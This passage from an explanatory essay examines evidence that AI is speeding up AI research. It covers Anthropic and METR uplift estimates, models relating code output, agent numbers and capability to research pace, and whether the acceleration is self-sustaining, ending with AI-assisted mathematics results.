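Anthropic's estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. This agreement is only modest support, because both estimates use Anthropic's data. The result surprised some forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times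 in 2026.

None of these figures estimates κ, the field-wide return to ability. Anthropic's models became more capable during the year, but its researchers may also have run many more copies of them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If Anthropic's use of AI grew even roughly as fast, the acceleration came from both more capable models and more copies of them.

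### From lines of code to research progress

AI has increased how much code researchers write far more than it has sped up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor added about eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

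Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise still implies a researcher uplift of more than two, meaning that AI more than doubles what each researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree with him. In his simplest model:

uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If the true share was a third, uplift would be 2, and if it was a quarter, uplift would be about 1.7.

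The estimate hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work. Every row of the next table is compatible with eight times as much code.

| σ | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift is similar whether σ is low or high. When σ is low, researchers move most of their time to other work, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller increase in speed is enough.

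A bigger problem is that new code may be worth less than old code. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and accounting for this reduces Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-assisted code can also be wordier. In a trial in early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, uplift would be between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers also use AI to produce things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. After considering these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5, assuming that AI speeds up only coding.

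Surveys give similar or lower figures. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

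In the survey, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to this than to a question about how much longer respondents would need to do equally valuable work alone, because several people have to coordinate. The answers were not clearly higher. Either coordination would take these workers little effort or, more likely, people do not account for it when they answer such questions.

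Self-reported gains are probably too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In the new survey, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains of any group.

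The same caution applies to surveys inside AI companies. In March 2026 the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers it very unlikely that AI helps as much as it would if every employee worked four times as fast. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

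Narrow tests can exaggerate progress even more. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup grew about 17-fold in less than a year, while the company's overall pace roughly doubled.

### What a doubled pace would require

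Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the uplift it implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

- Better software and more training compute both make models more capable. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
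- Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. After several months, the necessary uplift might be about 10 times.

Cotra compares the effect to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a larger speedup than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people get less than ten times as much done. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. She adds that her estimate is close to the speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported, though self-reports have been too high before.

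Her estimate is much higher than Kwa's. Greenblatt's formula raises labour to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.8 would make software progress 1.8 times as fast. Cotra's first step implies that software accounts for between half and two thirds of growth in capability, so overall progress would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as before. That is close to METR's estimate for models from all developers.

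Kwa and METR could both be right if uplift kept growing after the second quarter of 2026, or if AI helped a lot with work other than coding. Otherwise, either the acceleration was less than twofold or research depends more on labour than these formulas assume. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the measurements are becoming less reliable. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

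### Why more agents may not help

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Doubling the number of agents may add much less than improving them, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that quickly picks every apple up to a certain height but cannot reach the rest. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is:

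remaining = h · e^(−a − p) + (1 − h) · e^(−p)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, a is how much the agents search, p is how much people search, and e is about 2.718. The first term covers the low apples, which agents and people can both find, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find.

The next table compares agents that can reach 40 per cent of the improvements with better agents that can reach 60 per cent. Each month, an agent adds 1 to a and a person adds 0.1 to p, so an agent searches ten times as fast as a person.

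| Agents | Found in a month with a reach of 40% | People who would find as many | Found in a month with a reach of 60% | People who would find as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.9 | 38% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 35% | 4.2 | 52% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 5.1 | 60% | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 40% | 5.1 | 60% | 9.2 |

One copy of the better agent finds almost as much as any number of copies of the weaker one. The first copy of the weaker agent does the work of about three people, but the eleventh adds almost nothing, so ability can't be converted into headcount at a fixed rate.

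Most models of takeoff treat AI as multiplying the researchers' efforts or adding to their number, so better AI permanently raises the pace of progress. In the apple-picking model, agents cause a jump in progress when they arrive and then stall. People keep finding the same percentage of the remaining improvements as before, until a better AI system causes another jump.

The history of NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell suggested for an experiment on groups of agents, gives some support to this picture. Since May 2024, a public contest has cut the time needed to train it to a fixed standard from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, an average reduction of between 4 and 5 per cent per record. By April 2026, only four recent improvements were marked as AI-assisted. Cunningham and Shetty describe two, which saved about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by replacing slow loops and combining two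 operations. By contrast, people developed Muon, a new training method that saved 21 per cent and that other AI developers have since adopted.

This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because Muon dates from October 2024, when training still took half an hour and large savings were easier to find. Agents have also found improvements that an expert had missed. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent work for about two days on his small training program. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Most were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet groundbreaking research.

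Cunningham and Shetty estimate that AI agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in one week to one month. Running the same agent again would not double the gain, because the first run had already found most of the improvements the agent could find.

They expect agents to do best where tests are quick and need little computing power, such as finding better ways to prompt a finished model. Improving the first and longest stage of training is harder, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and computing power.

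METR's finding of a faster pace over a whole year does not rule out this model. Companies release new AI systems so often that a series of jumps could look like steady growth. Unlike the robots in the comparison, real agents also help people work faster, and each human discovery may bring new improvements within the agents' reach. Both effects would let AI raise the pace of progress for longer than the model suggests.

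### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Progress that has become twice as fast will not necessarily keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would do so with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed one:

return to R&D × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

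One paper puts the return to R&D, r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain of the three, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the product of all three to reach 1. That threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

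They roughly estimate that the actual increase in productivity has been 9 per cent a point since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though they see ample evidence that the gain from each point has been rising. Over ten points, a gain of 15 per cent a point compounds to 4.0 times the original productivity, and 9 per cent a point to 2.4 times. Ten points take about four months at Anthropic's recent pace, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year.

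The threshold arises because, when r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Each doubling also makes AI about 4.5 points more capable. If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, a doubling multiplies productivity by about 1.9, which nearly offsets the extra effort. If each point raises it by 9 per cent, a doubling multiplies productivity by only 1.5, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

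The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of growth by a factor of 3 per year for the first stage of training, but they also cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 for all stages together. The next table shows the threshold for each estimate if research effort triples every year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Increase in research productivity needed per point |
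|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times a year | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent a point would be enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, because companies are using so much more AI. Faster growth in effort would lower r and raise the threshold.

The figure of 9 per cent is also shaky, because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. At 9 per cent a point, productivity quadruples over 16 points. If people who report a fourfold gain have really only doubled their productivity, the increase is about 4 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that engineers' productivity differs from total research effort, which includes experiments.

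Older studies of AI provide a second estimate of the effect of capability. They imply a γ, the value of capability relative to the number of AI researchers, of between 0.15 and 0.3 for each point on the index. Making AI one point more capable would then be worth as much as having 16 to 35 per cent more copies of it, and making it ten points more capable would be worth as much as having 4.5 to 20 times as many. These figures are very rough because they combine two sets of studies with different tasks and older models. The apple-picking model also implies that no single exchange rate between ability and headcount could be right.

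Cunningham and colleagues convert γ into an effect on research effort by multiplying it by AI's share of research spending, on which they have no data. If that share were 10 per cent, each extra point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent. The effect would reach the 15 per cent threshold only if AI accounted for at least half of research spending.

Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. AI might improve that part quickly, but even if it eventually needed no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Overall efficiency could at most double, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

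Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, the public cannot examine METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR's main estimate also compares the average pace in two periods, so it would be about the same if progress had doubled in speed once and then stayed level.

### Results in mathematics

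Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, but early in 2026 AI was still mostly solving the easier problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, said people had solved about fifty of them with AI's help and some six hundred remained. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump higher than any person but either reach the top of a wall or fail, and seldom make partial progress. He thought the next big advance in models might bring a few more solutions.

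By November, AI was solving much harder problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

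The unsolved Erdős problems could help separate the effect of researchers' ability from the effect of how many there are. Researchers could measure how much ability adds by giving successive models the same problems and computing power, then counting how many each model solves. They could measure the effect of searching more by varying the number of copies of a single model.
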